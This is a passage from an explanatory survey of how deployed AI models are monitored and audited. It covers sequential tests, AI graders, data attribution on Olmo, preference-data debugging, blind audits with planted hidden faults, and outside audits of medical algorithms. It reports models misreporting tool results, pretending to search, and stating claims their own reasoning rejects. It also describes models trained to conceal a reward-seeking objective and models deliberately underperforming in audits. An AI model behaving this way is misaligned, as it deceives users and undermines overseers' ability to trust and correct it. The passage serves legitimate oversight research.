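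Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give a sequential test with a full guarantee. Each response gets a score from 0 to 1, for instance 1 if it violates the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Let $R_0$ be the expected score in the reference period, $R_s$ the expected score in period $s$, and $\epsilon$ the deterioration that the developer will tolerate. The system is acceptable as long as

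$$\bar R_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}R_s\;\le\;R_0+\epsilon\quad\text{for every } t.$$

The true values are unknown, so the monitor calculates an upper limit $U_0$ for $R_0$ and a lower limit $L_t$ for $\bar R_t$. It raises an alarm when $L_t>U_0+\epsilon$. On an acceptable system, the chance that it ever raises an alarm is at most $\delta$, which the developer chooses.

The guarantee holds however the traffic changes, but it requires correct labels for some randomly chosen examples in every period. Labels from users' complaints would not qualify, because complaints are not a random sample. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the monitor may still be slow to catch a real fault.

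In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model and gave it harder questions from step 200 onwards. Each step supplied one correctly labelled answer and 15 labelled only by another model. They used the correct labels to estimate and remove the labelling model's average error. The true running error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500. With the correct labels alone, it came at about step 530, so the extra 15 answers per step helped only a little. The team had accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a lower chance would have delayed the alarm further.

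Another drawback is that $\bar R_t$ averages over the system's whole life. Suppose a chatbot stays at its reference error rate for a year, and then a fault raises the rate by twice the tolerance. The average takes another year to reach the limit. Zhang and colleagues aim to catch lasting deterioration, and they point to other tests that follow the current rate. A developer who ships changes every week should use one of those tests, or at least restart the average with each release.

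Sequential tests also suit outsiders who can only query a system. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) presents a sequential fairness test that lets the auditor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

### How many responses it takes

Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of requests wrong. A fault then affects 0.8% of requests and raises their error rate to 30%. The overall rate rises by $0.008\times25=0.2$ percentage points, from 5% to 5.2%. To detect a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of success (the test's *power*), a developer must grade roughly

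$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

responses from before the change and the same number from after it. For 5% and 5.2% this comes to about 190,000 responses per period. If people do the grading at one a minute, each period takes more than 3,000 hours.

Now suppose the developer knows which servers have the fault and compares them with the others. The rates are 30% and 5%, and the same formula gives 33 responses from each group. The formula is rough for samples this small, so about 40 from each would be safer. One person could grade them all in an afternoon. The example resembles a routing fault at Anthropic in 2025.

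In practice, the developer doesn't know in advance which servers to suspect, but can compare each server with a sample from the rest. Suppose there are 125 servers with equal traffic, so that the faulty one handles 0.8% of requests. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5% across 125 comparisons, each comparison must use a significance level of 0.04% instead of 5%. This raises the requirement to about 80 responses per server, or 10,000 in total, plus a shared comparison sample. That is still a small fraction of the 380,000 responses needed to compare the two periods.

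So a developer should divide the data before testing it, but the division has to match the fault. If the developer divided these requests by country and the faulty server handled traffic from everywhere, each country's error rate would rise from 5% to 5.2%, and there would be fewer responses per country in which to detect the rise. Faults can vary with server, software version, prompt version, language or conversation length, so it makes sense to record all of these with every request. A division that reveals the fault also gives the first clue to its source. A high error rate on one server suggests a serving fault, while a high error rate in one language across all servers suggests that the fault arose before serving.

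### Grading by another model

Even 10,000 responses are a lot for people to grade, so developers often have another AI model do it. The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of faulty responses it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good responses it passes. Suppose sensitivity is 80%, specificity is 98%, and 1% of responses are faulty. Out of 10,000 responses, the grader flags 80 of the 100 faulty ones and, by mistake, 198 of the 9,900 good ones. It flags 2.78% of responses in total, nearly three times the true fault rate, and fewer than a third of its flags are right.

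If $p$ is the share flagged, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the true rate is

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Here that gives $(0.0278+0.98-1)/0.78=0.01$, the true rate. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI graders and add a confidence interval. They estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a *calibration set*, a sample of responses that people have also graded. In simulations, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw flags almost never did.

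When faults are rare, the result depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If the specificity were 97.5% but the developer believed it was 98%, the formula would give a fault rate of 1.6% instead of the true 1%. Even if people checked 3,000 good responses to measure the specificity, the 95% interval for the fault rate would run from about 0.4% to 1.6%. If they instead graded 3,000 random responses directly, the interval would be narrower, from about 0.6% to 1.4%. Lee and colleagues assessed seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and found that none was accurate enough to improve on spending the same human effort on direct grading, though one was on an easier benchmark.

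An AI grader is useful because it can grade every server every day after a single calibration. Its errors also matter less when the developer is looking for a change, as long as they stay constant. With the grader above, a rise of one percentage point in the true fault rate raises the share flagged by 0.78 points, and the developer can notice this without knowing the exact specificity.

But a grader's error rates may differ from one model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared graders on answers from two models, using the formula's denominator $q_0+q_1-1$ to measure grader quality. This measure is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Fiedler also found a comparison in which using one set of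 error rates for both models made the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. Lee and colleagues allow error rates to be reused only if the grader's verdict depends solely on whether the answer is right. A new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot, so a developer should have people check some of its answers before comparing its flag rate with the old model's.

A more precise question can also make a grader more reliable. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) proposes using formal logic to write rules about sequences of events, such as "The assistant must get the user's consent before it makes a payment." A model labels the individual events, and a program checks whether their order breaks the rule. In the paper's experiments, small models used this way matched or beat much larger models that judged directly whether a rule was broken.

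### Measuring misbehaviour in real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's method of having a new model answer real conversations before its release, and reports how well the method works. The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, from August 2025 to March 2026, and four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. A grader based on GPT-5 checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the simulated replies and in the real replies after release.

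The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating something as true that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misreporting or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
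| Reinforcing delusional or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The forecast caught the threefold rise in misreported tool results. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across all the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. The method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in the rate of prohibited content, while OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts got seven right.

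On average, its forecasts of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The forecast for the browser trick was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the replay set-up. They concluded that with a perfect set-up their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

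The forecasts and the later measurements are both raw counts from the same grader, so they share its errors. If the grader wrongly flags a certain kind of harmless reply, it will do so before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. These errors can distort the rates of the rarest categories most. A grader that wrongly flagged one in 20,000 harmless replies would produce five false flags per 100,000, about the measured rate for reinforcing delusions. The researchers validated their graders but did not correct the rates for the remaining errors.

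The study also found that misbehaviour rates varied over time even while the same model was in use, and for a typical category they varied more over time than between models. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. A monitor that used a single good week as its reference period would therefore raise alarms about ordinary variation.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) measured harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.048% of them, it found signs that the user had actually formed a distorted picture of reality. The 95% interval, 0.045% to 0.052%, is about as wide as sampling error alone would make it, so it probably doesn't account for the grader's errors. The risk of harm varied greatly by subject. Software development made up about 40% of conversations and carried very little risk, so an average over all traffic would understate the problem in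 riskier subjects.

### Complaints as a signal

User complaints take little effort to collect and can reveal faults that no grader was looking for. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, when OpenAI had no test for it. But people complain only about what they notice, and the number of complaints also rises with press coverage and the number of users. Ratings can even mislead, because a flattering model may well get more thumbs-up ratings as it gets worse.

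Complaints are much more useful when the developer can link them to technical records. If the chatbot handles a million requests a day and one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to a complaint, the fault that affects 0.8% of requests raises total complaints from about 350 a week to 364, which nobody would notice. On the faulty server, complaints rise from about three a week to 17. That increase justifies grading a few dozen random responses from that server. The developer should grade new responses rather than rely on the same complaints, because with 125 servers, one will often get unusually many complaints in a given week by chance.

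### Privacy and inspection

Much of this monitoring doesn't require anyone to read a conversation, because server and version records contain no conversation text and a grader can report only totals. In its study of real conversations, OpenAI removed identifying details automatically and used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used for improving models. It also left out temporary chats, business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so the published rates don't cover those uses and would not have revealed a fault in how the model reads attachments.

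OpenAI acknowledges that outside auditors generally can't see real conversations, which give the best evidence of how a model behaves. As a public substitute, the company's researchers tested 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough for a rough check on a company's claims, but not for catching a small fault.

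Privacy and accuracy conflict most directly when a developer calibrates the grader, because someone has to read real answers to find out how often it is wrong. The developer can limit the reading to conversations that users have agreed to share. But people who share their conversations may ask about different things from people who don't, so the grader's error rates may differ on the conversations nobody is allowed to read.

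## Experiments that trace a behaviour to training data

When monitoring suggests that a fault such as flattery arose before serving, the developer has to look for its cause in training. The counterfactual test is whether the flattery would go away if the developer removed certain training examples and trained the model again. Retraining a large model once for each example is too expensive, so *data attribution* methods estimate which examples caused a behaviour, and the developer retrains only to check the most likely candidates.

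Much of the public evidence comes from Olmo, a family of language models made by the research institute Ai2. Ai2 publishes the training data, recipes and intermediate checkpoints along with the final weights, so outsiders can change one stage of training and re-run the later ones.

### Comparing checkpoints

The experiment that takes the least compute requires no retraining. A researcher runs the same test on the checkpoint from the end of each training stage to see where the behaviour appears. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) did this for a bias towards harmless options in Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct. The bias stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning, then jumped at the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of responses, making the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. A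 related model, Olmo 3 32B Think, went through the same kinds of training but never acquired the bias. Its preference pairs ranked reasoning, while the first model's ranked chat responses, so the data are a more likely cause than DPO itself.

Other weaknesses enter earlier in training. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that Olmo 3 was already vulnerable to fabricated statistics after supervised fine-tuning, and that no later stage fixed this. The tests began with the fine-tuned checkpoint, so the weakness may date from pretraining. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), a small pretrained Olmo 2 model was given a record of a game move that had just failed, which made it more likely to repeat the move for 82% of the test items. Preference training removed most of this effect, though one series of checkpoints can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.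 *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracks flattery across training stages in a similar way.

A comparison of checkpoints can narrow the search to one stage, but that stage may have used hundreds of thousands of examples.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate what would change if one example were missing, without any retraining. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights and $L(z,\theta)$ for its loss on example $z$. Training looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. Now suppose the developer counts $z$ slightly more heavily, by an extra weight $\epsilon$. The best weights shift a little, and calculus gives the rate:

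$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ measures how the loss on $z$ changes with each weight. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the whole dataset. Where $H$ is small, the average loss rises slowly as the weights move away from their trained values, so a gradient of a given size moves them further.

Let $f$ measure the behaviour, for instance the log-probability of a flattering reply. Removing $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, which gives

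$$f_{\text{without }z}-f\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

If the result is negative, the model would flatter less without $z$, so $z$ encouraged flattery.

The approximation holds for small changes, but developers who want to remove a fault usually have to remove many examples. Suppose a toy model has one weight and learns only the average of 100 numbers, which is 10. With half the squared error as the loss, $H$ is 1. The formula predicts that removing one 22 would change the average by $(10-22)/100=-0.12$, close to the true change of −0.121. But if 25 of the numbers are 22s and the developer removes them all, the separate predictions add up to −3, while the true change is −4.

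The main obstacle for a large model is the size of $H$. For a model with seven billion weights, $H$ has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. A common approximation called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces the layer's part of $H$ with a product of two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with two matrices of 17 million entries each. EK-FAC then re-estimates the size of $H$ along the product's main directions, and a small added constant keeps the inversion stable. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which large training runs generally don't reach.

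Someone still has to calculate a gradient for every training example. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, needed about two hours on eight H200 chips to score 25,000 examples for a seven-billion-weight Olmo model. They used 1% of the fine-tuning examples and trained only an adapter, a small add-on to the weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of examples, the full set would take about eight days.

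### Cheaper scores and text matching

Rosser and Lee also tried three kinds of method that need less computation. One measures how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) on prompts that bring out the behaviour, then looks for training examples whose activations shifted in the same direction. Another uses a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations to separate responses that show the behaviour from those that don't. The simplest uses another language model to rate how strongly each training example would encourage the behaviour. None of these methods has a derivation like the one for influence functions, so retraining is even more important for confirming their results.

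Text-matching tools such as Ai2's OLMoTrace instead search the training data for long word-for-word passages from a model's answer, and return matches within seconds. This is useful for checking whether a model has copied something, or where a false claim might have come from. But a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. If a phrase occurs in 10,000 documents, removing one of them would change almost nothing, and the model might have produced the phrase without any of them.

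Training data can also cause a behaviour without containing text that matches it. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) studied how the brands that models favour shift during preference training. The researchers searched 260,000 Olmo 3 preference pairs for requests for advice in 26 product categories. In the pairs they found, the better response named the favoured brand three times and the worse response once. Other preferences shifted too. When asked to choose a sauce, a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model picked pesto 5% of the time after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after DPO. Another language model had judged about half of the pairs, and its general taste may have passed to Olmo through its judgments on unrelated subjects.

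*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studies a more extreme case. A model with a preference for elephants generates sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picks up some of the preference, even though searching the numbers for "elephant" would find nothing.

### Testing attribution by retraining

The convincing way to check any of these methods is to remove the training examples it ranks highest, retrain the model, and compare it with a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random. The random removal is needed because a smaller dataset can weaken a behaviour regardless of which examples are removed.

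Rosser and Lee first tried this with a planted fault. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of their test questions, which were unrelated to that advice. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the examples | Share that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
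|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC, the most mathematical method, did worst. With 800 answers per model, its small lead over random removal could be due to chance. It found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method did, but removing the examples it chose helped much less. The share of planted examples that a method finds is therefore an unreliable substitute for retraining.

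Researchers then studied seven behaviours that had appeared in Olmo 3 without anyone planting them, including bold formatting, a liberal lean, giving both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of training examples that each method ranked highest, then retrained the model. For six of the seven behaviours, no method did reliably better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the training documents combined "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern", but removing 10% of the data didn't reduce the model's use of the phrase. Deleting every bold marker from the training text also didn't make the model's answers less likely to contain bold.

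The exception was refusing harmful requests, which filtering did reduce. Rosser and Lee also tested adding examples instead of removing them. A model trained only on coding problems showed no increase in refusals, but adding the examples that the judge or probe ranked highest for refusal brought refusals back. Training on coding problems alone was enough to produce the other behaviours to some degree.

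Their best guess is that most of these behaviours belong to an assistant-like character that the model had already half learned before fine-tuning, so almost any fine-tuning data would bring it out. In support of this, filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint from before Olmo's training on reasoning and chat-like text. Fine-tuning might instead teach the behaviours through tiny contributions from nearly every example. In both cases, many sets of examples are each enough to produce the behaviour, so removing one set and seeing no change doesn't rule out fine-tuning as a cause.

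The experiment was a scaled-down version of Olmo's fine-tuning. It used 1% of the data, trained an adapter instead of the full model, and tested each behaviour with 100 questions. A full-scale run could produce different results for behaviours that depend on rare examples.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

In June 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a method for finding faults in preference data before training a model on that data. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* explains the method in plain language, and Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They studied Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 used for Olmo 3.

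The researchers began with a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, and passed both responses in each pair through it. A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations into separate features, turned each response into a list of active features. A feature might activate on refusals, for example, or on religious language. They grouped about 65,000 features into 814 concepts, based on which features tend to activate together.

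Next they sorted the pairs into 512 topics by the concepts present in either response, ignoring which response was the better one. Had they used the preferences to form the topics, any pattern of preference within a topic would have been partly of their own making. For topic $k$ and concept $m$ they then calculated

$$\Delta_{k,m}=\bar u_{\text{inside }k}-\bar u_{\text{outside }k},$$

where $u$ is the share of the concept's features that fire only in the better response, minus the share that fire only in the worse one. Suppose that on requests for dangerous information $u$ averages −0.3 for refusal, and that elsewhere it averages zero. Then $\Delta$ is −0.3, and the prediction is that training will make the model refuse less on that topic. Subtracting the average outside the topic corrects for general differences, such as better responses being longer. The researchers kept only patterns with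 the same sign in both halves of the data. Goodfire has put the results in a public viewer.

A second version of the method starts from the prompt and measures which concepts the data reward when a user raises a particular subject. This version is better at finding narrow quirks.

To test the predictions, the researchers trained the model on the pairs and measured how its responses changed. The topic-based predictions explained 90% of the variation in these changes across concepts ($R^2=0.9$), and the prompt-based ones explained 58%. These figures come from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B trained on Olmo's data, not from an Olmo model. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the 90% doesn't show how well the method would predict behaviour on users' own questions.

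Goodfire sells a product based on the method, so a result from a separate team is useful. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used only activations on the preference pairs to predict changes in the values that Olmo 3 7B expresses. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. They also found that safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. A longer post on this work, *Where do LLM values come from* (2026), describes Goodfire's study as concurrent. The two teams reached broadly similar findings using different methods.

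### The harmful requests

One prediction was that training on Dolci would make models more willing to help with harmful requests. Many of the pairs responsible for this presented a dangerous request as fiction. The preferred response went along with the story, and the other refused.

To find such pairs throughout the data, Bhalla and colleagues used the average difference between the fine-tuned model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts as a "refusal direction". They scored every response along this direction and ranked the pairs by how much more the worse response resembled a refusal than the better one did. Then they dropped the top 5%, about 13,000 pairs, and repeated the preference training.

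They also tried *reward shaping*, which keeps every pair but changes the training objective. It reduces the effect of pairs that reward compliance over refusal and increases the effect of pairs that reward refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses in safety tests. The first three models were trained on Dolci, and the fourth, a version of Llama, was trained on an older Ai2 dataset.

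| Model | Before preference training | After it | Without the top 5% of pairs | With reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

Filtering out the suspect pairs before training is close to a proper counterfactual test. For Olmo 3.1 32B, preference training raised the rate by 5.3 points with the pairs and lowered it by 3.9 points without them, so the pairs account for a difference of about nine points. The filtered model kept nearly all of the gain in general ability. Preference training raised the average score on 17 tests from 58.8% to 69.8% with the pairs and to 68.8% without them.

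Reward shaping produced lower rates of the behaviour but is weaker evidence about the cause. It can teach the model to refuse more than the original data would have, so it might have worked even if the fault had come from somewhere else. It also made the model comply with fewer harmless requests. Olmo 3 7B complied with 98% of them after ordinary preference training, 93% after filtering and 80% after reward shaping.

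For the smaller models, the table gives the best of several settings, which makes the repairs look slightly better than they are. The researchers tried only one setting of each repair on Olmo 3.1 32B, so the figures for that model are more trustworthy. The main results don't include a run with a random 5% of pairs removed, though random removal seems unlikely to cut harmful responses by nearly two-thirds. The test also implicates 13,000 pairs only as a group, without showing which of them mattered.

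### Faults that filtering did not fix

The prompt-based version revealed a fault that auditors would be unlikely to test for. In a small cluster of preference pairs, the prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred response contained the scene, and the rejected one was a refusal. After preference training, Llama 3.1 8B wrote such stories more readily, and its score for the genre's typical elements rose from 3.26 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale.

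Removing the cluster didn't fix the problem. The score was 3.91 afterwards, and 3.83 after the researchers removed every pair whose prompt mentioned flatulence. They then found a much larger cluster of such stories in the supervised fine-tuning data, so the fault may have started at that earlier stage, and preference training may only have amplified it. To confirm this, they would have had to remove the stories from the fine-tuning data and re-run both stages.

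Three other narrow faults were nearly as hard to fix. On 100 requests for resources about sensitive subjects, the number of invented web links rose from 37 to 412 during preference training. Removing the 9,732 pairs whose preferred response matched a pattern for web links lowered the number only to 354, so those pairs accounted for less than a sixth of the rise. The trained model also flattered people more when they asked confused questions about physics, although its sycophancy on general tests had barely changed. Reward shaping at its strongest setting removed less than half of the increase in flattery. The model had also become better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, and none of the repairs had much effect on this.

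These failures fit Rosser and Lee's results quite well. Both teams changed how a model handles harmful requests by filtering its training data, but had little success with behaviours that overlap with many others. Refusal may be unusually easy to trace because a response either refuses or doesn't, and because one direction in the activations captures most of the difference. A developer who reads only the results on harmful requests would probably expect too much from these methods.

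### Blind audits

All of these experiments start from a known behaviour or dataset. In a *blind audit*, investigators instead receive a model with a hidden fault and have to identify it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained a model to pursue high reward-model scores in unintended ways, trained it further to conceal this objective, and gave it to four teams who knew nothing about the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. If each had the same chance of success, that chance could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

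An audit's outcome can depend on what the investigators have access to. In another audit that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, investigators who could only send prompts and read replies failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Human audits are also hard to repeat, because the teams already know the answer.

AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the investigator. It planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a subtle loyalty to Russia, in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B. Each copy was trained either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it, and then trained not to confess by one of two methods, which makes 56 models. The agent ran on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It passed an investigation if any of its ten final guesses was right.

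The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many fragments of plain text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. A similar tool, which had the target write the user's messages instead of its own, reached 53.2%. These tools work partly because a model tends to reproduce the kind of text it trained on. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When asked to write users' messages, it kept inventing users from Anthropic, which led the agent to identify the behaviour. An outsider can sometimes learn about the training data this way without seeing it.

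Tools that read the model's activations helped less. Averaged over five such tools, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but fell slightly below ordinary chat on the hardest. A tool that was supposed to make the target more honest cut success to 22.3% overall, because the target admitted to faults it didn't have and the agent investigated them. Agents also never tried the basic text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

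AuditBench measures whether an investigator can name a behaviour, which comes before tracing it to particular training examples. A stronger agent would probably do better now.

### Planted faults and natural ones

How a fault is planted affects how easy it is to find. In AuditBench, which used the same 14 behaviours for each combination of training methods, the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% for the hardest combination to 51.3% for the easiest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that regenerating the training data by a different process was enough to make a planted fault harder to read from a model's activations, and to change which training methods left the clearest traces. A tool's score on one set of planted faults is therefore a poor guide to its score on another set, and an even poorer guide to its performance on faults that nobody planted.

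Planted faults are also probably easier to deal with than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, while natural faults may be more diffuse. Rosser and Lee's judge eliminated the planted fault but did no better than chance on most natural behaviours. In Goodfire's validation, the researchers rewrote about 5% of the training data to mention goblins, and the model then mentioned them in around half of its responses. Their repairs worked much better on this fault than on the physics flattery. OpenAI had a naturally occurring goblin problem, which it traced by comparing reward scores.

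Defenders of planted faults can reply that only these have a known answer, so only these can be used to measure how often a method misses a fault. That is a good reason to keep using them, but with varied training methods, as AuditBench does, and alongside natural faults. Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* studies a natural fault. Olmo 2 7B refuses certain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but after preference training it complies if the request also includes a formatting instruction. Goodfire used a probe to rank the preference pairs. To check the ranking, it retrained the model after either removing the top 30,000 pairs or swapping the better and worse responses in each.

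The other objection is that most of these methods need things that only the developer has. Influence functions require the weights and the training data, and retraining also requires the recipe and a lot of computing power. Fully open models partly answer this objection. Ai2 quotes Leon Bergen of Goodfire saying that, with Olmo, "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. Outsiders can use Olmo to learn which methods work, and anyone who builds on it can trace its faults directly.

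Researchers can't assume that a closed model shares an open model's faults or their causes, since even two versions of Olmo 3 had different biases after preference training. Only a closed model's developer can remove the suspect data and retrain the model to test whether that data caused the fault, so the evaluation group METR wants developers to run such tests after incidents.

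## Outside audits of deployed systems

People outside a company can test the product it sells, but they can't retrain its closed model. How far they can trace a fault depends mainly on what they can see besides the system's answers.

### When auditors can see what the system predicts

US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They obtained its risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outsiders, they also had the algorithm's input data, knew what it was designed to predict, and could see the patients' later diagnoses, test results and bills.

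If the scores measured need equally well for both groups, Black and white patients with the same score $R$ would on average be equally ill. With $H$ for the number of chronic conditions, that means

$$E[H\mid R,\text{Black}]=E[H\mid R,\text{white}].$$

The hospital automatically picked patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

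The fault was in the specification, because the developer wanted to find the patients with the greatest need but trained the algorithm to predict the cost of their care. In the hospital's data, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540) because unequal access to care reduced spending on them. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore have understated how ill Black patients were.

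The researchers reported the bias to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients and helped them look for a better label. According to Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers, an algorithm that predicted a mixture of cost and chronic conditions reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives the figure as 84%. This trial was close to a full counterfactual test, but it doesn't show that hospitals switched to the new version.

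The same report quotes the company, Optum, calling the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals also rely on other information, above all doctors' expertise. The programme was meant to work that way, but 18.2% of its patients were Black, hardly more than 17.7%, so doctors don't seem to have made up much of the difference.

### When auditors have only scores and patient records

Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals. One of its products warns staff about sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. The tool did not need review by the US medical regulator before hospitals used it, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that no formal system monitored it across hospitals.

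*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis tool with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The tool's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and only about 12% of patients with an alert went on to have sepsis. It identified just 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated promptly.

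In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the labels. He explains that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor intervened. The tool was in effect trained to predict when doctors would notice sepsis. On this account, the fault lay in the choice of what to predict, as it did with the cost algorithm.

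Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the study lacked the validation and tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. The objection has some merit, because the model's accuracy differed between sites in a later study of nine hospitals, which the university describes in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Singh also said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. But a hospital buys a warning system to learn of cases that its doctors have missed, and Epic couldn't measure how well the model found those cases using its definition.

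Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested Singh's explanation without seeing Epic's training data. They recalculated the tool's accuracy on 77,582 stays at the same hospital after discarding its later predictions. For the last row of the table, they kept only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since any of these orders suggests the doctors already suspected sepsis.

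| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
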